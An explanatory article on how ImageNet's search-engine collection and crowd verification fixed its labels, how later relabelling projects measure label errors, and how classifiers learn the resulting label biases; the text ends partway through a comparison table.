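# How ImageNet's image collection shaped its labels, and the biases models learn against human judgement

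## How were ImageNet's pictures found, and what fixed their labels?

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs sorted into more than 20,000 categories. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and a team at Princeton University first presented it in 2009. Computer-vision researchers use it to train programs that recognise objects and to compare them. They mostly compare programs on ImageNet-1k, a subset of 1,000 categories in which every picture has exactly one label. How the pictures got their labels matters because programs trained on them learn whatever patterns the labels follow, and programs tested on them get credit only for matching the labels.

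### Classifiers, labels and the contest

A classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks one class from a fixed list. The label is the class that the dataset records for that picture. Researchers train a classifier on a large set of labelled pictures, called the training set, by adjusting its internal parameters so that its outputs match the labels more often. They then measure its accuracy on pictures not used in training. ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167 training pictures (papers often round this down to 1.2 million), a validation set of 50,000 and a test set of 100,000. The organisers keep the test labels hidden, so most papers report results on the validation set instead. For this reason, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, use "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably.

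The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the classifier's first guess equals the label. For a classifier f and N pictures x₁ … x_N with labels y₁ … y_N:

top-1 accuracy = (number of pictures with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

The formula has a term for the label, y, but none for what the picture shows. If a photograph shows a strawberry and an apple and its label is "strawberry", the answer "apple" counts as an error.

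That example comes from Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, who ran the ImageNet contest. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), they explain that they gave each picture one label because labelling everything was too expensive. For a smaller companion task, they calculated that asking about 200 classes in each of 60,000 pictures would take 80 times the effort of asking about one class in each of 150,000. By the same arithmetic, checking the 50,000 validation pictures against all 1,000 classes would need 50 million answers, even if each question were asked only once. To compensate for the single labels, they used top-5 error, which lets a classifier name five classes and counts a failure only if none of them is the label, whereas top-1 accuracy allows only one guess.

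The contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017 and made ImageNet-1k the standard test, since every group trained on the same pictures and was scored against the same hidden labels. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winners' top-5 error as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 (when the neural network AlexNet won), 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification track. A trained person's error is about 5%, so some writers called the later winners superhuman. These errors are rates of disagreement with the labels, so the word means only that the programs matched the labels more often than a person did.

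The contest has ended, but the dataset is still in use. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) find in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1k is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition. The best classifier in their comparison, EVA-02, reaches 91.3% against the original labels on validation pictures that show at least one of the 1,000 classes. At that accuracy, a few percentage points of labelling error are as large as the gaps between competing models.

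### Queries drawn from WordNet

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a lexical database of English that researchers at Princeton started in 1985. WordNet groups words that share a meaning into a synonym set, or synset, and gives each synset a short definition. It arranges the synsets in a hierarchy, in which a whippet is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. Each ImageNet class is one synset. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) counted around 80,000 noun synsets and set out to find 500 to 1,000 good pictures for most of them.

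With this choice, Deng and colleagues deliberately separated ImageNet's labels from everyday speech. They compared their collection with the ESP game, an online game in which two players type words for the same picture and try to match each other. Players mostly typed words at what psychologists call the basic level, such as "bird" rather than the equally correct "sparrow" or "vertebrate". ImageNet spread its labels much more evenly over the hierarchy and had 147 categories of dog, so a label such as "whippet" did not record the word that people would volunteer.

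To find pictures for a synset, the team queried several image search engines. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, point out that the 2009 paper does not name them; Russakovsky and colleagues later listed the photo-sharing site Flickr among the sources. The first queries were the synonyms in the synset. Search engines then returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team made more queries by adding a word from a parent synset whenever that word also appeared in the synset's own definition. WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so the team also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". It also translated the queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using the WordNets of those languages. After removing duplicates within each synset, the team had more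 than 10,000 candidate pictures per synset on average.

Most of these candidates were wrong. Deng and colleagues put the average accuracy of image search at around 10%, a figure they took from an earlier project that had sent WordNet's words to search engines and kept the results unchecked. The search also determined the only label a picture could receive, before anyone had looked at it. A picture returned for a whippet query would enter the dataset as "whippet" or not at all. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) calls the class whose query retrieved a picture its proposed label.

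### The yes-or-no check

In the second stage, people checked the candidate pictures through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can take on small paid tasks. Each worker saw a set of candidates for one synset, along with its definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked whether each picture contained an object of that synset. The team wanted varied scenes, so the instructions encouraged workers to say yes regardless of clutter, the number of objects or whether they were partly hidden. Tsipras and colleagues call this the CONTAINS task. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) repeated the check by showing each worker a grid of 48 pictures for a single class and asking them to pick out the ones that showed it.

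Workers make mistakes and disagree, so Deng and colleagues collected several votes per picture and varied the number by synset. For each synset, they first had at least ten workers vote on each picture in a random sample. They used these votes to build a table showing how likely a picture was to be good, given the votes it received. Two unanimous yes votes gave a confidence of 0.97 for "cat" but only 0.83 for "Burmese cat", and a third yes vote raised the latter only to 0.90. Every remaining picture then collected votes until its confidence passed a preset threshold, which might take five workers for a Burmese cat and far fewer for a cat. In one example from the paper, six workers looked for a Burmese cat in three pictures and were unanimous on only one of them.

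The procedure guards well against careless workers but less well against a mistake that most workers share, because the confidence table is based on the same crowd's votes. If nearly everyone mistakes a different breed for a Burmese cat, pictures of that breed will count as good Burmese cat pictures and pass the threshold.

The team had an independent group of people check pictures from 80 randomly chosen synsets at each depth of the mammal and vehicle branches, and the group found 99.7% of them correct on average. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 pictures from the contest's test set and found five errors, which is again 99.7% correct. Later relabelling efforts report far more errors, about 12% of the validation labels according to Volkov and colleagues. Part of the gap may arise because people who only have to confirm that a label is correct can approve many labels they would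 not have picked from a list.

Workers could accept or reject the proposed label, but they could not replace it with a better one. Tsipras and colleagues stress that the workers did not know what the other classes were. The method was cheap enough to cover millions of pictures, and others adopted it. Luccioni writes in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* that the de facto standard for building AI datasets is to scrape the web and then have Mechanical Turk workers validate the results.

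### A thousand classes and a second round of collecting

For the first contest, in 2010, the organisers chose 1,000 synsets at random and then removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 of them, partly because a new task required programs to draw a box around the object, which makes little sense for a category such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, and the list has not changed since.

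No class could be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, so "dog" and "whippet" could not both be on the list. Classes could still overlap in other ways. "Space bar" and "computer keyboard" are both classes because neither is a kind of the other, yet almost every picture of a keyboard shows a space bar. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) lists many such cases, along with pairs that differ only in WordNet, such as "laptop" and "notebook" or "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a convex lens for starting fires, but hardly any pictures of such lenses remained after the search engines and workers had selected the images, and both classes now hold pictures of sunglasses.

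The training pictures came from the existing ImageNet. For the validation and test sets, the organisers collected new pictures with the same method and split them at random between the two. Kisel and colleagues date this second round up to three years after the first. The same queries sometimes returned different things. The training pictures for "canoe" are mostly canoes, with many kayaks and other boats among them, while the validation pictures for "canoe" are all kayaks. A model can therefore learn the class well from the training set and then be tested on a different kind of boat.

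### One desk, three possible labels

Kisel and colleagues discuss an ImageNet-1k photograph of a crowded desk. Its label is "mouse, computer mouse", but they count objects from at least eleven other classes in it: computer keyboard, space bar, monitor, screen, notebook, laptop, desktop computer, desk, iPod, website and printer.

A query for the mouse synset must have retrieved this photograph, given the procedure above. Workers then saw it with a definition of a computer mouse, found a mouse, and said yes. If a query for "monitor" or "desk" had retrieved it instead, workers would have seen it with that definition, found the object, and also said yes. The same photograph could therefore have received any of three labels, with workers answering honestly each time. It could even have become a candidate for all three classes at once, because removing duplicates within each synset would not have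 prevented that.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a similar case with a second desk. The validation picture is labelled "monitor", but later raters also found a mouse, a keyboard, a desktop computer, a desk, a lamp and a studio couch in it. If a classifier answers "monitor" for the first desk and "mouse" for the second, each answer names an object in the picture, but top-1 accuracy counts both as errors.

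Volkov and colleagues conclude that the search query, rather than "any property of the image itself", typically determines the label of such a picture. This is slightly overstated, since a picture of a desk without a mouse should have failed the check. The picture's content limits which labels it could plausibly receive, and the query determines which of those it gets.

### How far such a check can clean the data

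The desk pictures have true labels, but the search also returns pictures with false ones, which the check is meant to remove. A short calculation shows how well it can do this.

Let e be the share of retrieved pictures whose proposed label is wrong. Let a be the rate at which workers accept pictures with a right label, and b the rate at which they accept pictures with a wrong one. Out of all retrieved pictures, a share eb is wrong and gets in, and a share (1 − e)a is right and gets in. Among the pictures that got in, the share still wrong is therefore

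eb / (eb + (1 − e)a)

In an invented example, a fifth of the pictures are wrong (e = 0.2) and workers accept 95% of the right ones (a = 0.95). If the wrong pictures are lookalikes, such as a similar breed of terrier, workers might accept 80% of them (b = 0.8). The share of accepted pictures that are wrong is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.76), or about 17%, barely below the original 20%. If the wrong pictures are clearly something else and workers accept only 10% of them (b = 0.1), the share falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.76), or about 3%.

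Equivalently, the check multiplies the odds that a label is wrong by b/a, so when b is close to a, those odds barely change, however careful the workers are. The real search results were much worse than one in five. With nine in ten pictures wrong, a final precision of 99.7% would require workers to be about 3,000 times less likely to accept a wrong picture than a right one. Several votes may well achieve that for a picture unrelated to the query, but probably not for a lookalike.

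Majority voting removes errors that workers make separately, but it can slightly increase the share of errors when most workers make the same mistake. Suppose that three workers vote independently at the invented rates above and the majority decides. If each worker accepts 10% of the wrong pictures, the majority accepts under 3%, and the share of accepted pictures that are wrong drops to 0.7%. If each worker accepts 80% of the wrong pictures, the majority accepts about 90%, and that share rises from 17% to 18%.

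Tsipras and colleagues expected the second situation to be common in ImageNet. They argue that the question put to workers was leading and that untrained workers cannot tell apart the 24 terrier breeds among the classes, so workers would often accept the search engine's mistakes.

The class "tiger cat" looks like a case of this. WordNet defines it as a domestic cat with a striped coat, but the phrase is also a common name for several wild cats of Central and South America, which have their own WordNet synset, and a search engine may match the word "tiger" alone. The search engine receives only the words, so only the workers benefit from the definition that Deng and colleagues had argued keeps each class unambiguous. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, over the training pictures of this class, and it assigned 24% of them to "tiger", 57% to "tabby" and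 7% to "tiger cat". These are a model's guesses, not an expert count, but Kisel and colleagues trust the 24% as an estimate of the share of tigers in the class. People rarely mistake a tiger for a house cat, so the workers who accepted the tigers were perhaps going by the name.

### True labels and preferred labels

In the literature on ImageNet, "human preference" means the label that people judge to describe a picture best when they can see the alternatives. This is different from the preference ratings that companies collect to train chatbots. Beyer and colleagues showed raters a picture with up to eight candidate labels and asked, for each label, whether the object it named was present. When a model and ImageNet disagreed about a picture and the raters confirmed only one of the two labels, that counted as a preference for that label.

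Workers can accept a label in the CONTAINS task and still prefer another in this comparison. The object may be a minor part of the scene, like the mouse on the desk, or the label may seem reasonable until workers see a better one. Beyer and colleagues show a feather boa that ImageNet labels "quill" and a school bus that it labels "passenger car". A worker who sees a mass of feathers and the word "quill" may well say yes, but would probably switch to "feather boa" if shown both labels. Workers have no reason to prefer "sunglass" or "sunglasses" over the other, so which one ImageNet records is close to random.

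ImageNet's annotators did not choose its labels, even the odd ones. The survey *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) nevertheless attributed several labels that referred to a tiny part of the scene, in pictures a contest-winning network had got wrong, to the annotators' "labeling preference". It suggested that researchers might model that preference to improve their scores, but a model that learned to predict these labels would be learning which pictures a search engine returns for which words.

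The label from the image search is sometimes more accurate than the human raters' choice, though. Web pages about animals often come from people who know the species, and a photographer who writes "Norfolk terrier" under a picture may own the dog. Raters can judge better than a search engine what a picture of a desk mainly shows, but they may not know a terrier's breed. For this reason, Beyer and colleagues counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth rater, beside their five human ones, for every picture that ImageNet had labelled as an animal.

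## How often do the labels disagree with people, and with which people?

To learn which label people prefer, researchers have to show them the alternatives, but an untrained worker cannot keep 1,000 classes in mind. Relabelling projects have therefore used classifiers to shorten the list. In 2020, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 validation pictures, ten from each class, and pooled the top five predictions of ten classifiers for each picture. With the original label added, this left about 14 labels per picture.

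### One label at a time, then side by side

The team first ran the CONTAINS task on all of these labels. Nine workers judged each picture for each label. A picture's selection frequency for a label is the share of workers who accepted that label. Each grid also included at least five control pictures that already had the label in ImageNet, and the team discarded the work of anyone who missed most of them.

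Workers accepted some other label at least as often as the original one for nearly 40% of the pictures, and at least half as often for more than 70%. The 40% includes ties, so it is not an error rate. A picture of a monitor on a desk counts if all nine workers accept both "monitor" and "desk", and so does a picture of a portable computer if they accept both "laptop" and "notebook". Even when workers saw only one object in a picture, they often accepted as many as ten labels for it.

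In the next task, CLASSIFY, the team showed new workers all the labels that at least half of the earlier workers had accepted, together with a few that might name a second object. Each worker picked one label for every distinct object, guessing where necessary, and then named the main object. The team left out pictures for which the original label was the clear favourite, and 150 for which nobody had accepted it. Nine workers labelled each of the remaining 6,761 pictures.

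Workers chose far fewer labels when they could compare them. They could often tell the classes apart once they knew the options, so much of the earlier confusion came from asking about each label alone. A majority saw two or more objects in 2,156 of the 10,000 pictures, and in 650 of these a majority also named something other than the original label as the main object. Pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, are typical. They do contain the helmet, but workers tend to say that they mainly show a military uniform.

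Over the whole sample, the workers' main label matched ImageNet's for about 80% of the pictures. Some of the mismatches must be the workers' own mistakes, since they too had to guess at terrier breeds.

### ReaL: weighing five raters

Beyer and colleagues extended the idea to all 50,000 validation pictures. They started with 19 models and had five computer-vision experts label 256 pictures. They then searched for the group of models that proposed at least 97% of the experts' labels with the fewest extra labels. The chosen group had six models and cut the average number of proposed labels per picture from 13 to 7.4. If all six models' predictions matched the original label, the team kept it without human review, so raters saw only 24,889 pictures. Five raters answered yes, no or maybe for each proposed label, and were told to answer yes or no only when they were 95% sure.

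To combine the answers, the team used a method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It gives more weight to reliable raters without knowing the right answers in advance. In a simplified version that ignores "maybe", rater r accepts right labels at a rate aᵣ and wrong ones at a rate bᵣ. The votes on a label then give

odds that the label is right = prior odds × (product of aᵣ / bᵣ over the yes votes) × (product of (1 − aᵣ) / (1 − bᵣ) over the no votes)

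How often each rater accepts right and wrong labels is unknown at first, so the method starts from a rough guess at the right labels, such as the majority's, and uses it to estimate each rater's rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the odds that each label is right, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. For example, with invented rates, a yes from someone who accepts 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 9. If that person accepted 60% of wrong labels instead, their yes would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

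This weighting did better against the experts' labels than a simple majority vote, which recovered only 71.8% of them. But the formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it cannot detect a mistake that most of them share. ImageNet's original confidence tables have the same limitation.

The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The other 3,163 pictures ended up with no label, and Beyer and colleagues dropped them.

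### ReImageNet: definitions that follow the pictures

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators instead of using crowd workers. The annotators were aged 16 to 50 and included some dog enthusiasts and car buffs but no wildlife experts. The researchers sorted the classes into 97 related groups so that one person would usually handle the classes that are easiest to confuse.

Before labelling a group of classes, an annotator looked through the pictures in each class and wrote a working definition to fit them, whereas the original procedure chose pictures to fit a definition. WordNet defines "ear, spike, capitulum" as a spike of grain, but almost all the pictures show corn, on the cob or in some other form, so the class needed a new definition.

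The annotators then drew a box around each object and gave it one or more classes. For help, they had up to five boxes from an object detector and the 20 classes that OpenCLIP ranked highest, with sample pictures of each. They could also answer "not sure" or "none of ImageNet classes". From time to time, the team gave several annotators the same pictures without telling them and compared the results. These comparisons and a group chat kept revealing cases that the guidelines did not cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team revised the guidelines as it went and is now rechecking all the pictures under the final version, but expects only minor changes.

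In the current version, 28,685 pictures (57%) have only the original label. In another 15,279 (31%), the original label is right but other classes are also present. The original label is wrong for the remaining 6,036 (about 12%), including 1,886 (3.8% of all pictures) that show no ImageNet-1k class. Altogether, 33.3% of the pictures have more than one label.

### Why the published rates differ

At least two other projects have relabelled part of the validation set. Shankar and colleagues (2020) relabelled 20,000 pictures in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag pictures whose labels seemed doubtful given a trained model's predictions, then asked five crowd workers about each one. The percentages below are calculated from the picture counts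 that Volkov and colleagues give for all of these projects. The last column includes pictures for which a project accepted no label.

| Project | Pictures covered | More than one label | Original label not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 flagged pictures | 11.0% | 42.1% |
| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL) | 50,000 | 14.9% | 15.4% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% | 4.5% |
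| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% | 18.0% |
| Volkov and colleagues (ReImageNet) | 50,000 | 33.3% | 12.1% |

Some of the spread arises because the studies divide by different sets of pictures. Northcutt and colleagues' percentages apply only to pictures that an algorithm had flagged as suspect. The 2,289 pictures behind their 42.1% figure make up 4.6% of the validation set, which is a minimum error rate because nobody checked the unflagged pictures. Kisel and colleagues give that study's estimate for the full set as about 20%, which would require many errors among the unflagged pictures. Beyer and colleagues report a multi-label rate of about 29% of the pictures that raters saw, which were half of the set. Dividing by all 50,000 pictures gives 14.9%.

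The projects also differ in what they count as visible. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every object, however small. Annotators zoomed in and found a minivan below a hot-air balloon and socks on people near a fountain, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team then limited the task to objects that a viewer notices immediately, but it still attributes its high multi-label rate to having first asked for every object. In ReaL, by contrast, an object could get a label only if at least one of the six models proposed it.

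Duplicate classes also affect which pictures count as multi-label. In ReaL, a photograph of one pair of sunglasses can count as multi-label because it has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses" as labels. Tsipras and colleagues allowed one label per object, so they would count the same photograph as single-label. ReImageNet's annotators chose one name from each set of near-synonyms, but they gave a woollen cardigan both "cardigan" and "wool", and the software added "mushroom" to every "agaric". About 900 of ReImageNet's multi-label pictures have no second box with its own label, so the extra labels describe the same object.

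The error rates depend on similar choices. Shankar and colleagues mainly wanted to add missing labels, which may be why they rejected so few. Tsipras and colleagues' 18.0% includes 1,327 single-object pictures for which untrained workers merely preferred another class. ReaL's 3,163 pictures without a label count as errors in the table, although the raters may only have been unsure about them. Without those pictures, ReaL's error rate would be 9.7%.

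Projects with similar totals can still disagree about which labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares ReImageNet with ReaL after setting aside the 2% of pictures with an unsure annotation in ReImageNet, which lowers ReImageNet's error rate to 11.1%. For 48,912 pictures, the two projects agree 86% of the time on whether the original label is right. If they had picked their errors independently, at the same rates, they would still have agreed on 77%, because most labels are plainly right. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only about 0.39.

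ReImageNet and ReaL both reject the labels of 3,008 pictures. ReImageNet alone rejects another 2,402, and ReaL alone rejects another 4,448, mainly because ReaL's raters often accepted no label for a picture. At least one project therefore rejects the label for 20% of the pictures, but both reject it for only 6%. The 12% figure is a reasonable single estimate, but ReaL accepts about 44% of the labels that ReImageNet rejects.

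Combining relabelling projects does not settle how often the original labels are wrong. Kisel and colleagues combined four earlier relabellings and found that 57.2% of the validation pictures had been reviewed by more than one project, but the projects gave identical labels for only 33% of the validation set. Where the projects agreed, the original label was correct for nearly 94% of the pictures.

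### Tigers, laptops and identical photographs

The collection procedure produced particular errors in some classes. In "tiger cat", for example, OpenCLIP's guesses suggest that about a quarter of the training pictures show tigers. The estimate is credible because the model rarely misjudges tigers elsewhere. Kisel and colleagues report that it assigned the label "tiger" to 99.2% of the pictures in the "tiger" class and to none in the "tabby" class.

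The class also holds domestic cats that could equally be tabbies, and small wild cats such as ocelots, margays or oncillas. Each group got in through a different weakness:

- The tigers probably matched one word of the query, and workers who had seen "tiger" as an alternative would surely have moved them.
- The wild cats share the name but do not fit the class's definition. ImageNet-1k has no class for them, so a longer list of labels would not have helped. Workers would have needed a "none of these" option.
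- The tabbies are there because the definitions overlap. WordNet gives a tabby a grey or tawny coat "mottled with black", and some dictionaries treat a tiger cat's stripes as a kind of mottling. No check could have separated the two reliably.

The CLASSIFY task would therefore have fixed the most embarrassing part of the class but left the largest part, the striped house cats, unchanged.

"Laptop" and "notebook" are a clearer example of the third problem. WordNet defines a laptop as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer". Neither is an ancestor of the other, so both could be on the list. A search for either word returns portable computers, and a worker shown either definition would accept them, so only the search query determined the label. Reading further would not have helped the workers, because Tsipras and colleagues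 found that even the Wikipedia links for the two classes overlapped.

OpenCLIP classified 36% of the "laptop" training pictures as laptops and 45% as notebooks. For the "notebook" pictures, the figures were 17% and 66%. Kisel and colleagues consider this close to guessing, and the model does recover the labels poorly. But it predicted "laptop" about twice as often for pictures from the laptop search, so the two searches seem to have returned slightly different kinds of photograph, even though a person couldn't sort them using the definitions.

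Exact duplicates give more direct evidence that the search query could decide the label. Because the ImageNet team removed duplicates only within each class, some files entered twice under different class names. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation pictures that also appear in the training set, always with a different label. Kisel and colleagues confirmed that number and found another 5,836 training pictures with an identical copy elsewhere in the training set, nearly always under another class. They also found a slightly altered pair in which the validation copy is labelled "computer mouse" and the training copy "mousetrap".

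In each of these pairs, the pixels are the same and the crowd approved both labels, so only the way each copy entered the dataset can explain the difference. The duplicates cannot show how common such arbitrary labels are, because the team had already deleted the copies whose labels matched. But 797 pictures are 1.6% of the validation set, and a model that memorised its training data perfectly would get them wrong.

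### What ecologists found

The disagreements described so far came from crowd workers or trained amateurs, but specialists are better judges of wild animals. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 people with at least graduate-level training in the animals they would judge. These experts checked whether the label was right on each of the 13,450 validation pictures in the 269 classes of living wild animals.

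The experts rejected 12.3% of the labels, even though Luccioni and Rolnick resolved ties between experts in the label's favour. The experts answered much the same question as in the CONTAINS task, one label at a time, although they had also looked at the other classes in their group. Non-specialists checking ImageNet in 2009 found only 0.3% of labels wrong in the mammal and vehicle branches. The samples differ, but the size of the gap suggests that knowing the animals matters at least as much as the form of the question.

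Error rates ranged from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles, and in five classes at least 90% of the labels were wrong. In several of the worst classes, the query explains the mistake:

- "Goldfinch" means a species of Europe, Africa and Asia, but most of the wrong pictures show the American goldfinch.
- "Kit fox" is one species of fox, but "kit" is also a word for any young fox, and 92% of the pictures show the young of other species.
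- "Leaf beetle" is a family of beetles, but about half of the pictures show other beetles, mostly sitting on leaves.
- The black-footed ferret is endangered, nocturnal and rarely photographed. Only one or two of the 50 pictures show it, and nearly all the others show domestic ferrets indoors.

Specialists also disagree, though less than the crowd. Their agreement averaged 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They judged 11.5% of the classes to be unclear and 11.9% to overlap with another class. One specialist explained that "cricket" can mean a narrow family or a whole suborder, so calling a katydid a cricket "isn't necessarily incorrect". More expertise cannot settle a case like this, because the class has no agreed boundary.

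### The name or the pictures

An expert also has to decide whether to judge a picture by the name of its class or by what the class mostly contains. Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel four classes from the weasel family, with 50 validation pictures in each. The expert found the label correct for 44% of the "weasel" pictures, 68% of "mink", 32% of "polecat" and 2% of "black-footed ferret", a total of 73 out of 200. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) then renamed the last class "domestic ferret", which is what 40 of its pictures show. The new name raises the number of correct labels from 73 to 112, with the same pictures and the same identifications by the expert.

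When a class's name doesn't match its photographs, ReImageNet generally renames the class rather than discarding the photographs. The ecologists judged the photographs against the original name. Both report an error rate of about 12%, but the match is largely a coincidence, because each would mark some labels wrong that the other accepts. Renaming makes sense for testing a model trained on the same pictures, which will have learned to label pet ferrets "black-footed ferret". It makes less sense for someone who wants to use that model to find real black-footed ferrets, which are endangered.

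Everyday usage is another standard. In American English, "weasel" can refer to the whole family, so a person who calls a mink a weasel is using the word normally. Kisel and colleagues insist that no number of crowd workers can replace an expert for precise labels, but they also acknowledge that experts may use words differently from the public. For the crowded desk, where every proposed label is true, an ecologist's training doesn't help, and the obvious standard is what ordinary viewers think the picture mainly shows. The identity of a snake or a ferret, however, is a matter of fact that most viewers can't determine by looking.

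For animals, Beyer and colleagues counted the original label as a sixth rater in ReaL to add some of that missing knowledge. By the ecologists' count, the original label is right for 93% of the bird pictures, which is probably better than an untrained rater would do, so the extra vote should help for birds. For reptiles the label is wrong more than a quarter of the time, and for the black-footed ferret it names the wrong species in almost every picture. Beyer and colleagues describe their labels as comparable in quality to the originals for such fine distinctions, and suggest that measuring progress on them may require experts.

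Volkov and colleagues sometimes checked a label without an expert by finding out where the photograph came from. One validation picture has the label "Saharan horned viper", but the annotators suspected a sidewinder, a North American snake that looks almost the same. A reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which settled the question. This method takes time and works only if the original page still exists.

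All seven annotators come from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece or Latvia, and the team admits that it may have missed nuances in classes from outside their experience, such as "abaya", a robe worn by women in parts of the Muslim world. Repeated checks within the group would not reveal a misunderstanding they all share. Their shared table of definitions could also spread a misunderstanding, since one wrong definition affects every picture of that class.

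### When a model suggests the answer

The relabelling projects all used models to help people, so the new labels may partly reflect the models' predictions. Beyer et al. and Tsipras et al. let workers choose only from the original label and the models' proposals. Most of those models had learned their classes from ImageNet's labels, so a confusion between classes in the training set could also keep the right answer off the list. ReImageNet's annotators could pick any class, but they were shown OpenCLIP's top 20 predictions.

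In 2026, Kisel and colleagues tested how people respond when a model's answer differs from theirs. They had already relabelled 625 classes, leaving out most wild animals, and they returned to the pictures whose original label their annotators had rejected. For each picture, they showed an annotator four answers in random order, without their sources: the original label, the team's first correction, and the guesses of an image-text model and GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal language model.

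GPT-4o's answer differed from the team's correction in about half of the pictures the team had corrected. When annotators reviewed these disputed cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own in 52.6% of those with a single label and 49.5% of those with several. They also judged their first correction completely wrong in 50.6% of the disputed single-label cases. That is roughly 500 of the 1,894 single-label pictures whose original label they had replaced, or about a quarter.

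These were the hardest pictures in the set, and the disputed ones made up only about 5% of all those relabelled, so the result is weak evidence of how often GPT-4o would be right on an ordinary photograph. It does suggest that careful amateurs are better at noticing that a label is wrong than at finding the right one.

It is harder to tell how far the annotators were correcting themselves and how far they were giving in to a plausible suggestion. The sources were hidden, so annotators couldn't trust an answer because it came from a machine or because it was their own. Volkov and colleagues still list nudging by model predictions among ReImageNet's limitations, and their second round of checking uses suggestions from multimodal language models throughout. A direct test would give the same pictures to annotators with and without suggestions, but they report no such comparison. The old worry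 about leading questions in the CONTAINS task therefore applies here too, in a milder form.

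## Do models learn the biases of the labelling procedure?

A model can learn label bias only if a picture contains some clue to the search that found it. If searches for "monitor" and "desk" had returned the same mix of desks, a model could only guess which of the two labels a desk received. If the results differed even slightly, training would reward a model for picking up the difference.

### What training for accuracy rewards

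A picture's label is the class whose query found it, provided that the workers approved. When a classifier answers y for a picture x, the chance of a match is therefore P(query = y | x), the probability that a picture like x entered the dataset through a query for y. The classifier with the highest possible top-1 accuracy always answers

f(x) = the class y for which P(query = y | x) is largest

The label a model learns to give need not be the one that most people would choose. For example, ImageNet-1k has separate classes for "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet, and "military uniform". Its classes have about 1,300 training pictures on average, however common the object is in the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the pickelhaube pictures, or 520, show a soldier in both helmet and uniform. Searches for "military uniform" return uniforms of every kind, so perhaps only 1%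 of that class, or 13 pictures, show a pickelhaube. Of the 533 pictures with both objects, 98% are labelled "pickelhaube". A model trained on them should give that answer every time, even if nine in ten people would say that the picture mainly shows a uniform.

The same reasoning predicts which labelling errors a model will copy. If a quarter of the "tiger cat" training pictures show tigers, about 300 tigers are labelled "tiger cat", compared with around 1,300 labelled "tiger". A model scores best by answering "tiger" for all of them, which corrects the error. Almost all the "black-footed ferret" pictures show pet ferrets, and no other class is meant for pet ferrets, so a model scores best by answering "black-footed ferret" for them, which repeats the error.

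In the pickelhaube example, the model only needs to recognize both objects, which a person would also notice, and output the label of the rarer one. A picture of a crowded desk contains the same objects whichever query returned it, so the model would have to use a less obvious cue, such as how closely the photographer framed the mouse.

Sometimes the images in two classes don't differ in any way that a model can use. Tsipras and colleagues looked at pairs of classes for which workers often accepted both labels for the same image. Models do well on some of these pairs, probably because the searches for the two classes returned different pictures. On other pairs, even the best models in the study get less than 40% of the labels right, and none can tell the two classes apart much better than chance.

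### An unbiased guesser

Beyer and colleagues tested for label bias by comparing models with an imaginary guesser. The guesser knows every valid label for a picture, according to ReaL, and picks one at random. If picture i has nᵢ valid labels, the guesser matches the original label with probability 1/nᵢ, so its expected accuracy on a class with N pictures is

(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_N) / N

The comparison uses only pictures whose original label is among the valid ones. For "desktop computer", 87% of the pictures also show a monitor, 78% show a keyboard, and most show a desk. A picture with three valid labels adds 1/3 to the sum, and one with four adds 1/4. If half the pictures had three valid labels and half had four, the guesser would score 29.2%, close to its actual score of 29.9%.

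Two strong models of the time, Noisy Student and Assemble-ResNet152, both reach 71.1% on this class. They choose the original label more than twice as often as the guesser, although the other answers also name something in the picture. Beyer and colleagues give four more examples, with an older network, VGG-16, for comparison:

| Class | Unbiased guesser | VGG-16 | Assemble-ResNet152 | Noisy Student |
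|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 29.9% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Convertible | 73.0% | 78.6% | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| Muzzle | 73.8% | 55.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
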